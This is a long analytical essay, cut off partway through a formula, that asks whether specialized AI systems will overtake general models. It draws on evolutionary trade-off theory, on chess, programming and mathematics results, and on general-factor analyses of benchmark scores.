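Biologists have long used a trade-off frontier to study why some species specialize. *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2006) models an animal that eats two foods. The frontier is the boundary of the set of feasible designs, where a mutation that makes the animal better at eating one food makes it worse at eating the other. The model assumes that a species reaches the frontier and then evolves along it. Draghi (2021), in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, points out that such models can't represent a population that is still poorly adapted to both environments. Anyone who expects specialized AI to return thinks that current general models are likewise still short of their frontier.

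Another model covers the approach to the frontier. *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions* (Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher's geometric model, in which an organism is a point in space, each environment has an ideal point, and fitness falls with distance from it. Far from both ideal points, the directions to them almost coincide, so a small random change that helps in one environment usually helps in the other, but between the ideal points the directions are opposite.

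The table gives the shares of very small changes that help or harm when the two ideals are 2 units apart and the organism is equally far from both. The frontier is the straight line between the ideals.

| Distance from the frontier | Help in both environments | Help in one, harm in the other | Harm in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

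In this model, trade-offs appear late, as the forecast requires. They appear when the distance to the frontier becomes small compared with the distance between the two ideals, but that point has no particular relation to human ability. An AI might pass human level at a distance of 10 or 0.1 from the frontier.

Changes without trade-offs are also more likely to spread through evolution. A new mutation is usually lost by chance, and its probability of becoming established is roughly twice its average advantage. A mutation that gives a 4 percent advantage in each of two equally common habitats has about an 8 percent chance of becoming established, but that chance falls to about 2 percent if the mutation instead gives a 2 percent disadvantage in one of them. Connallon and colleagues modeled four kinds of trade-off, and in each, mutations with trade-offs made up a smaller share of established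 mutations than of new beneficial ones.

For AI, the frontier also depends on the available parameters and computation, because more of either enlarges the set of systems that developers could build. If developers reach superhuman performance mainly by increasing these resources, the frontier moves outward too, and a general model may stay as far inside it as before. Trade-offs return only if the gap between models and the frontier narrows.

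Even on the frontier, two particular tasks need not conflict. Tikhonov, Kachru and Fisher (2020) note that when many traits are involved, the trade-off between any few of them isn't fixed, because another trait can worsen instead. A reader commenting on Erik Hoel's essay applies the same idea to AI, which might give up throwing stones accurately at mammoths to get better at predicting the stock market. A general system on the frontier could therefore keep improving at everything people want as long as it had useless abilities to give up.

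### Hoel's impossible superorganism

Hoel first published the essay in July 2017 and has since updated it; it now appears in The Intrinsic Perspective. He proposes a "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, intelligence and engineering, under which adapting a system to one thing makes it worse at others. This principle is broader than the no-free-lunch theorems, on which he does not want to rest his case because they cover all possible problems, however likely each one is.

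Hoel's main argument is an analogy with a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest organism now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such an organism can be defined but could not exist. He says the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, moves with agility, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker and quickly factors enormous numbers. In his view, a system that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that had sacrificed some abilities to maximize others.

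The superorganism has to beat the best specialist in every environment, so a single defeat rules it out, but a superhuman general AI only has to beat people. It could play imperfect Go and factor numbers more slowly than a dedicated program, and still do both better than any human. As the reader's comment points out, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and no trade-off prevented that. The comment also compares intelligence with speed. The speed of light is an upper limit, but it leaves room for machines vastly faster than people.

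The analogy with bodies is also imperfect. An orca cannot become small enough to multiply like a bacterium and then return to hunting, but software can load different instructions, or devote all its computation to one problem and then switch to another. This flexibility removes conflicts that arise only because a body has one shape at a time, though it does not remove limits on what a model can store.

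Hoel's evidence from AI predates today's general models. He cited how hard it was to get a network trained for one task to do well on another, and experiments by Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of video games. He also wrote that specialists were already replacing generalists, meaning that narrow neural networks were replacing people. Those networks differed from people in much more than breadth, so this did not compare specialists and generalists with equal resources. In a later note, Hoel concedes that individual AI agents can now do well at multiple tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

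His principle also doesn't predict when specialists should outperform generalists. Hoel expects it to apply more strongly in more varied and changeable environments, so it is about how much a system has to cover. It gives no reason for the trade-off involved in covering a fixed set of tasks to get worse once a system becomes better than humans at them.

### Insects that specialize without a visible trade-off

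Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to biology. They cite a 1988 review of ecological specialization by Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno and its successor, *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*, by Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012). From the second review, they take the statement that a generalist carries genetic traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Forister and colleagues, however, were describing an assumption of older models, and they report that experiments have mostly failed to support it.

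Researchers usually test for this trade-off by raising siblings from many insect families on two different plants. If adapting to one plant made insects worse at eating the other, families that did well on the first should do badly on the second. But the correlation between performance on the two plants is nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero. Some families are more vigorous than others and do better on both plants. Futuyma and Moreno had already suggested in 1988 that such trade-offs might be uncommon.

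*What We Don't Know About Diet-Breadth Evolution in Herbivorous Insects* (Hardy, Kaczvinsky and colleagues, 2020) also reports "strikingly little genetic evidence" for the trade-offs that were supposed to explain why most of the roughly half a million described species of plant-eating insects eat only a few kinds of plant. Many of the genes that affect performance on one plant make no difference on another. In true bugs and in moths and butterflies, evolving the ability to eat one group of plants usually makes a lineage *more* likely to evolve the ability to eat a second. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* reports a similar result for plants. In both a generalist species and a related specialist, the genotypes that did well in one level of light could also do well in others.

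Some trade-offs are real. A stick insect whose color hides it from birds on one plant may stand out on another, and a soapberry bug with a shorter beak feeds better on some hosts and worse on others. Experiments can also miss trade-offs. Forister and colleagues note that many used weak designs or measured only young insects, and that a few genes with opposite effects could keep a species from doing its best on every plant. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out disadvantages to breadth, but it does show that widespread specialization is poor evidence of a trade-off, because specialists can be common where nobody can find one.

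#### Specialization by neglect

In Draghi's simulations, each organism has one set of genes for a common environment and a separate set for a rare one, so improving in one never reduces fitness in the other. A perfect generalist is possible and would outcompete any specialist. But fewer individuals live in the rare environment, so selection on performance there is weaker and the population adapts to it more slowly. Once the gap in fitness between the two environments is large enough, selection favors avoiding the rare one altogether. If a quarter of habitats are of the rare type and rejecting one carries a 10 percent risk of death, this happens when fitness is about 15 percent higher in the common environment than in the rare one. The population can then remain specialized even though a better generalist was possible.

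The process resembles training a model on a rare task, where examples are few and training on common tasks can erase what the model learns from them. In Draghi's simulations, beneficial mutations for the common environment interfered with those for the rare one, especially when the two sets of genes were inherited together. This kind of specialization comes from the path a population took. A developer who found that a general model was weak at a rare task for the same reason could supply more examples of it, which evolution can't do.

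*Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast* describes an experiment that found a different disadvantage of breadth. Yeast lines that adapted to salt did worse in other conditions, whereas lines that adapted to copper showed no such trade-off. But lines exposed to alternating conditions ended up less fit than lines that had evolved under a single condition, even in copper. Breadth can therefore slow adaptation even when adapting to one condition does not make an organism worse in others.

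#### Costs that appear late

The closest biological parallel to the forecast about AI is a 2015 experiment by Satterwhite and Cooper, which Draghi cites to show that trade-offs in adaptation can appear late. One would expect this of populations approaching a frontier. However, Draghi also cites experiments in which the trade-offs varied greatly between replicates, so they can appear late but don't always do so.

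Evidence from insects also counts against the forecast. Insects that specialize in one plant choose better places to lay eggs than generalists do, and decide faster whether to accept a plant. A common explanation is that a small nervous system can attend to only a limited number of cues. Forister and colleagues infer that specialization should help most in animals with limited neural capacity, such as insects. If the same holds for AI, specialists' advantage is largest among small models and shrinks as models grow.

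### The curvature of the frontier

If generalists can use more resources than specialists, why isn't every species a generalist? *The problem of mediocre generalists* traces this question to the ecologist Richard Levins, who answered it in 1962 with what he called fitness sets. A fitness set contains every combination of skills that an organism could have, and its outer edge is the trade-off frontier. Levins found that whether specialists win depends on which way this edge curves, so the existence of a trade-off is not enough to predict the result.

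Rueffler and colleagues describe a range of such curves with a single formula. If the best possible skill on either food is 1, the frontier is

$$x_1=(1-\theta)^{1/z},\qquad x_2=\theta^{1/z}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the skills on the two foods and $\theta$ runs from 0 for a specialist in the first to 1 for a specialist in the second. The number $z$ sets the curvature. An even generalist has $\theta=0.5$.

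| $z$ | Shape of the frontier | Generalist's skill on each food | Generalist's total | Specialist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bulges outward | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | Straight | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Bends inward | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

A generalist has the higher total when the frontier bulges outward, because an animal can then give up little skill on one food to gain a lot on the other. If the frontier bends inward, a compromise is bad at both. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* finds the same effect of the frontier's shape in a model of microbes that divide their effort between enzymes. With a straight frontier, a generalist that splits its effort evenly grows half as fast on each food as a specialist on that food. Bending the frontier inward makes the generalist slower still, and the species evolve toward specialization.

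#### Diminishing and accelerating returns

The curvature also describes the return on effort. Doubling the share $\theta$ of effort that an organism puts into the second food multiplies its skill with that food by 1.41 when $z=2$ and by 4 when $z=0.5$. In 2012, Claus Rueffler and others extended this reasoning to groups whose members can divide their work. Cooper, Frost and colleagues restate and apply this analysis in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*. In the basic case, diminishing returns favor a group of identical generalists, and accelerating returns favor specialists.

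Returns accelerate if a task requires a lot of setup, or if two tasks disrupt each other. For example, some bacteria both photosynthesize and take nitrogen from the air, but photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that capture nitrogen.

Specialists can also do better than generalists without accelerating returns if members of the group differ from the start, as partners from different species do, or if specialists help one another enough. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the structure of a group can favor specialization even when its benefits level off. In a branching chain of cells, for instance, helpers pass most of what they produce to neighbors that concentrate on reproducing.

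Scaling laws for language models show strongly diminishing returns, so the frontier bulges outward and favors breadth when skill is measured by loss. But the curvature depends on how one measures skill. Suppose the value of a result rises with the fourth power of skill. The generalist with a skill of 0.71 on each task then produces a value of 0.25 on each, or 0.5 in total, while a specialist still produces 1. Measuring the same systems by value therefore favors specialists.

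*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, gives an invented example of sharply accelerating returns. It rates an AI's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100, and takes the AI's power to be the product of the three. Suppose designs rated (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) require equal effort. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized design is the most powerful, even though multiplication penalizes weakness in any area. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one area. That follows only if a developer can gain about 90 points in one area by giving up about 5 in each of the other two.

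#### What the curvature means for AI

The organisms Levins compared have to use the same body for both foods, but someone who uses AI can choose a different system for each task. The totals in the table therefore matter less than the separate skills. The specialist is better at its own task on either curved frontier, by a margin that depends on the curvature. The generalist's skill at that task is 29 percent lower on the outward curve and 75 percent lower on the inward one.

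Those percentages don't measure ability relative to humans. Suppose the best specialist a budget allows is 100 times as good as a person on the relevant scale. A generalist equally good at both tasks is then about 71 times as good as a person at each if the frontier bulges outward, and 25 times as good if it bends inward. Specialists outperform the generalist at their own tasks in both cases, but the generalist would still be a single system far better than people at both tasks.

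Rueffler and colleagues point out that Levins's method also ignores the effect of competitors. In their model, animals that specialize in one food make it scarcer and leave more of the other. For traits such as the ability to find or catch food, a population with an inward-bending frontier can therefore evolve toward the generalist and then split into two specialists. For other traits, such as the time needed to handle food, Levins's prediction holds and the two specialists don't coexist. AI developers also compete for customers, so a specialist may do well in a neglected market without being much better at the work.

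### What a small advantage is worth

The value of a specialist's advantage depends on how much its user gains from a better result. In the example with two tasks that share no features, the difference in loss between the general model and the specialist on the rare task shrank toward zero as both models grew, while the general model's loss rose to about 5.4 times the specialist's. The table shows what the specialist's lead is worth for three rare tasks: forecasting a bakery's sales, bidding against a rival for the same shares, and checking a railway timetable for clashes.

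| Width of both models | Bakery's daily saving with the specialist | Bids the specialist wins | Specialist's lead in checking timetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $46 | 69% | 0.46 |
| 50 | $9 | 74% | 0 |
| 500 | $0.90 | 74% | 0 |

The bakery loses an assumed $100 a day for each unit of average squared error in its forecast. Its losses depend only on the absolute level of error, so the specialist becomes less valuable as both models improve. If the specialist saves only 90 cents a day, a single bakery would have little reason to use a separate system. A chain of a thousand bakeries would still save $900 a day, which might pay for one.

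In the bidding, the firm whose estimate of the shares' value is closer to the truth takes the whole profit. If the two firms' errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, the specialist wins a share of the bids equal to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the general model's loss divided by the specialist's. The size of the errors drops out, so a constant ratio keeps the specialist just as valuable when both firms are wrong by a thousandth of a cent as when they are wrong by a dollar. A commenter under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar point about elite sport. General fitness helps in nearly every sport, but among the best athletes in the world the tiniest differences decide who wins.

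The specialist's advantage depends heavily on the ratio. The example's 5.4 comes from tasks with nothing in common. When one model covers ten languages, the ratio for the part of the loss due to limited capacity is 1.29, and at that ratio the specialist would win only 54 percent of the bids. Luck reduces its advantage further if the winner is the firm closer to a later price and unforeseeable news moves that price. The specialist's chance of winning then approaches 50 percent as both firms' errors shrink.

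Timetable checking has a performance ceiling, because a checker that finds every clash cannot improve. In the table, the task has only five features. At width 5 the specialist represents all five and the general model only one, but by width 50 the general model represents them all too. The specialist's advantage therefore disappears as capability rises, and the two then differ only in price and speed.

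The specialist does not go from losing to winning in any of the three columns. In bidding, where it keeps its value, it was already ahead at width 5. So a constant ratio can explain why specialists would persist in such contests, but a return to specialization would require a change. The ratio might grow as models improve, or more of the economy might come to resemble the bidding. For example, once every system forecasts sales well enough for a bakery, developers may earn most of their money from customers who need to beat a rival, and a small advantage could justify a separate system for those customers.

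## Evidence from tasks where machines exceed people

Machines already match or beat the best people at some tasks, and these tasks show which kind of system has done so. A system can be general only in its learning algorithm, in its weights (the trained parameters), or only because it can call a specialized program for part of the work.

### Board games

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but the team trained a separate network for each game. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading engine, it won 155 games and lost 6. The two programs had equal thinking time but different hardware. The chess network could not play Go, so AlphaZero provides no evidence about whether one set of weights can master several games.

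General language models can play all three games, but much less well. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings for two such models and for their own hybrid, Queen. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) also reports their ratings for Queen's two parts.

| System | Type | Rating |
|---|---|---|
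| Leela network, without search | Trained only on chess, 240 million parameters | 2987 |
| Queen | Language model joined to the Leela network, 4 billion parameters | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 2071 |
| Queen's language model without the network | Small language model | 514 |

For comparison, the median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

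$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore take about one point from the Leela network in a hundred games. A complete engine also searches through possible continuations. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, a project that plays engines against one another, put Stockfish at about 3650, but on a separate scale, so one cannot subtract the other ratings from it. Google and OpenAI have released newer general models since this test, and ratings for language models also depend on how a test treats illegal moves.

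The general models had more resources in this comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that frontier models are about a thousand times Queen's size, and the Leela network is smaller still. Leela is a transformer, like the language models, so the type of architecture does not explain its lead. It was trained only on chess and takes the board as input in the form of 64 squares, while chess is a small part of a language model's training text.

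The gap is strong evidence that a specialist can beat far larger general models at a superhuman task, but weak evidence that capacity is the reason. If a frontier model has four trillion parameters, the Leela network is about 0.006 percent of its size. Nobody has shown that a general model with that much capacity set aside for chess, and trained on the same games, would play worse. Developers may have had little reason to train general models for chess when a free engine already plays it better than anyone.

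#### What the hybrid gains and loses

Queen combines general and specialized parts more closely than a model that calls an engine. Bhaskar and colleagues added layers that feed the Leela network's internal values into a language model with three billion parameters. They first trained only these layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions such as which pieces could give check. They then trained the model on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of moves in up to 15,000 positions.

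In the last stage, the model repeated one procedure seven times. It analysed the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combined those analyses into an explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. Stockfish helped screen the moves, so the training also depended on a second specialist.

Queen can explain its play, which the Leela network inside it cannot do, but it is 290 rating points weaker than that network. At that difference, Queen would score about 16 points in a hundred games against the network. Some of the network's skill is evidently lost when it is converted into language. A system that took each move from an engine and played it unchanged would avoid this loss. It would offer its user general abilities as well as superhuman chess, with all the chess ability in the engine.

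Protein folding is the other standard example of a task where specialized AI succeeds. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun, like Goldfeder and colleagues, says that the models that work well for proteins are specialized, but he hopes more generic scientific models will follow.

### Programming

In programming, a general model overtook a specialist, as OpenAI described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, that OpenAI trained further on programming. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth 100 points each.

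People also designed a strategy for o1-ioi. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. The later model o3 had no such strategy written for the contest. It produced about 1,000 candidates per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

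| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, choosing submissions at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the hand-made strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi without the usual limit | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. Under the usual limit on submissions, o1-ioi fell well short of that and o3 scored enough for gold, although OpenAI tested o3 after the contest. The researchers saw o3 write a slow but simple program and check its faster solution against the slow program's output. People had built that kind of checking into the strategy for o1-ioi, but o3 learned it in training.

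Both models had the same number of submissions, but OpenAI had trained o3 later and with more compute, including more reinforcement learning, much of it on code. A fairer test of specialization compares o1-ioi with o1, its close relative. On Codeforces, a programming contest website with ratings much like those in chess, o1 reached 1673 and o1-ioi reached 1807 before OpenAI added any hand-made strategy. Tuning therefore gave o1-ioi about a 68 percent chance of placing above o1. The complete strategy raised o1-ioi's rating to 2214, still below o3's 2724.

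Specialization helped, but a newer general model, o3, erased the advantage. OpenAI did not publish a version of o3 tuned in the same way, which might have been better still. A specialist can quickly go out of date when its developer keeps improving the general model, but it is unclear from this case which would perform better if both received the same training.

General models have since outperformed the best human contestants. OpenAI reported that its models solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved eleven. It said it had not trained the models specifically for the event. GPT-5, a publicly available general model, solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one.

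General models also lead in longer software work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 70 on an index of coding agents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 67. Fable ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, programs that let a model edit files and execute commands. These programs are specialized for coding, but the models also do legal, scientific and office work, so the index compares general models using specialized tools. It doesn't control for differences in the models' size or training, and it includes no specialist model with the same resources.

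### Mathematics

Dedicated systems led in contest mathematics as recently as 2024. That year Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language Lean so that a computer can check them. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and needed up to three days for a single problem. People first had to translate the problems into formal language.

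A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini, working in ordinary language, scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit. Google had tuned it for the contest by giving it a collection of good solutions to learn from and some advice on olympiad problems. The problems differed between the two years and Google did not disclose the training compute, so the result shows only that the tuned general model did better than the earlier dedicated systems.

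By 2026, general models were also working on research problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a product for computer use, software, science and professional work, and says it "helped solve long-standing open problems" in mathematics. OpenAI also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A single general product is thus very strong at research mathematics. But the word "helped" doesn't establish that the general model's weights alone produced the proofs, since a separately tuned version, a dedicated prover or human mathematicians may have supplied part of them.

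A proof checker complicates the classification less than a chess engine does, because it only accepts or rejects a proof that something else has found, whereas an engine chooses the move. A checker can still matter a great deal in training, because it lets a system rate its own attempts without a person, as LeCun notes (LeCun and Manyika), and practice on a very large scale.

In chess, specialized systems were ahead before they became superhuman and stayed ahead. In programming and contest mathematics, general models caught up with more specialized systems as performance rose to the level of the best people. None of these fields has yet followed the forecast, in which general models lead first and specialized systems overtake them once both exceed human ability.

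### A general factor in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores let researchers look at many tasks together. If models that are good at law also tend to be good at physics and coding, one number can summarize most of a model's scores. Statisticians call this number a general factor, after the one the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

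The strength of the factor depends mainly on how closely the tests correlate. With $k$ tests that all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the first component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation, accounts for a share

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the total variance. With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.79, this gives about 81 percent.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of frontier models, counting different effort settings of a model separately, on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models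 on ten benchmarks.

The first component explains a smaller share of the variance in more varied collections of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains about half, and a second component is of borderline statistical significance. Epoch AI has also compared models' rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that chose two.

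#### Why a general factor can coexist with a trade-off

A strong general factor does not rule out a trade-off between skills. Suppose three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 40 units to divide between mathematics and coding, and each unit improves only the subject it is spent on. They spend 6, 8 and 24 units on mathematics and the rest on coding. The correlation between the two scores is 0.82, even though every unit spent on one subject is unavailable for the other. Differences in budget hide the trade-off, much as differences in vigor can hide trade-offs among families of insects.

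Researchers have tried to remove some of these differences. According to Zhu, Kearns adjusted an older collection of scores for model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Many frontier developers do not publish their models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The general factor's estimated share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true share may not have fallen at all. A substantial general factor remained in both cases, so models that do well at one thing for their size or release date still tend to do well at others. Neither adjustment holds data, computation and training quality equal, which a comparison of designs on one budget would require.

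The Epoch AI post gives two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves performance at apparently unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, though the post's second component is slight evidence for the contingent one. Models with high values on it, mostly versions of Claude, are relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the priorities people attribute to Anthropic.

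If a specialist's advantage depended only on investment, a developer could gain a lead in one subject by dropping most others and spending the money there. A general developer with a larger budget could still match that spending in every subject, so the specialist would lead only while it spent more on its subject.

### Whether abilities separate among the strongest models

If frontier models were reaching a trade-off, their abilities should become less correlated, and the general factor should weaken from one generation to the next. No adequate test of this exists yet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) comes closest. It groups models by release date and measures the first component within each period. The table gives the results for four tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and writing code.

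| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With a fifth test included, on graduate-level science, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers' adoption of different designs and specialized training. The last period appears to show a larger change and a second factor, but its four models are too few for a statistical test, and Krakauer treats the second factor as unconfirmed. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

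A fall of this size could simply mean that the models had become closer in overall ability. Correlations shrink when that happens, because differences specific to each test then make up more of the variation in scores. If general ability contributes nine times as much variance to each score as those specific differences do, the correlation between tests is 0.9 and the first component's share on five tests is 92 percent. If the standard deviation of general ability then halves and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the share to 75 percent. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and some of the tests were nearing their ceilings, which tends to squeeze scores together.

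When Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. Most of the pattern is arithmetic, because removing the factor roughly measures each model's scores against its own average, and no model can score above its own average on every test. If five tests contribute equally, the average remaining correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not a trade-off exists. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated, while school arithmetic and graduate science are strongly negatively correlated. When Krakauer instead removed the trend over time, all ten correlations were positive, with an average of 0.71.

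More recent data show that models tend to improve at coding and science together, though with different emphases. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores for 34 models released from 2024 to 2026. The relation between coding gains and science gains varied fivefold among laboratories, and DeepSeek switched its emphasis from reasoning to coding between releases.

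The leading models of late 2026 differ in a similar way. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and holds the record in mathematics at 170, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues report a similar pattern for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). It came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

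No single general model is best at everything, then, but the model that wins at coding here is also a general model. We also can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI would have had to give up some performance in mathematics to match it, or only to spend more on training for software. These studies include no dedicated systems, because a chess engine or a protein model cannot take the other tests. A general factor among general models is therefore little evidence of how far a specialist could outperform them in its own field.

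## Whether better specialists mean many separate AI systems

The last premise in the argument for a return to specialists is that specialists outperform general models, so many distinct systems will result. But even if, for every task, a specialist beats a general model with equal resources, whether many separate systems result depends on where the specialization is located.

| Where the specialization sits | Example | Does it add independent actors? |
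|---|---|---|
| Parts of one network | Different parameters handle contracts and chemistry | No |
| Tuned copies of one base model | A radiology version and a legal version | Only if different owners run them, and they still share a base |
| Tools that a general system builds or calls | A chess engine | Usually not, since the calling system decides what they do |
| Independently developed systems with different owners | A drug company and a bank each train their own | Yes |

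### Specialists inside a general system

Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for a general system that "internally recovers specialization", and this exception covers far more than protein folding. Anyone who has a hundred specialists can put them in one package and add a component that sends each query to the right one. Apart from routing mistakes, the package does every task as well as the specialist for that task. It needs a hundred times the memory of a single specialist, but little more computation per query, and its users see one general product. So even if specialists are proven to perform better, developers could combine them to build a general system.

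A network can also develop this structure in training. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a translation system in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning.

Tuned copies of one base model are easier to separate, though a developer can also merge them by distillation, usually with little loss. Tomašev and colleagues expect such copies to conflict less than people in an organization do, and think one coordinating agent could deal with all of them directly, without layers of management. The copies might then behave more like departments of a firm than competitors. They would probably also share many of the base model's errors.

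Fast adaptation to new tasks, the ideal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, is itself a general ability. A system with this ability could train a protein specialist, use it for a day and then delete it. Drexler's report similarly describes general intelligence as the capacity to develop new capabilities. He imagines a broad collection of AI services, one of which develops new services.

### The case for diverse systems

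Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless expect a variety of models. They argue that the brain is a "system of systems", so no single system is likely to adapt as people do, and that builders should compose specialists into larger systems with carefully engineered coordination. They also think the field's concentration on models that predict one token after another slows research and may have trapped it in a design that is only locally best. They cite LeCun's argument that errors in such models compound. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that all $n$ tokens are right is

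$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that every token is correct is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.004 percent for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one, but a model that checks its work can fix mistakes. Even if the criticism is right, it supports using different architectures, and one company can use several, just as one person's brain contains many systems.

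Drexler argues from the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so people learn them in parallel, and he sees little benefit in merging the daily work of these fields. Someone who manages a chemical plant needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows, so Drexler expects broad systems to coordinate narrower ones. His account covers both services that develop within one system and services that different developers build independently, so he isn't predicting who will own them.

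In 2019 he could point out that recognizing faces, classifying images and translating languages each took a separate network. General models have since combined many such tasks, which is evidence against his doubt that a single system could generalize across most of human knowledge. His point about division of labor could still hold, because a general model may divide the work internally.

### What it costs to choose among many skills

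A better argument for separate systems is that a general system with many skills has to choose among them, and may choose badly. Li (2026) tested this with language models in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. A skill here is a short description of an ability, plus instructions for using it.

Li first converted teams of three or four agents into single agents. Each team member, such as one that solved a problem or one that checked the solution, became a skill. The single agents used 54 percent fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. Their accuracy was 2 points lower on one test, 4 points higher on another, and equal on the third. The tie means little because the third test, in programming, counted any program with valid syntax as correct.

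Li then enlarged the library. From templates in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and translation, Li generated 200 skills and built libraries of 5 to 200. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o received tasks that each matched one skill, and only had to name it. Li proposes that their accuracy follows

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac{\alpha}{1+(n/\kappa)^{\gamma}}-\epsilon I$$

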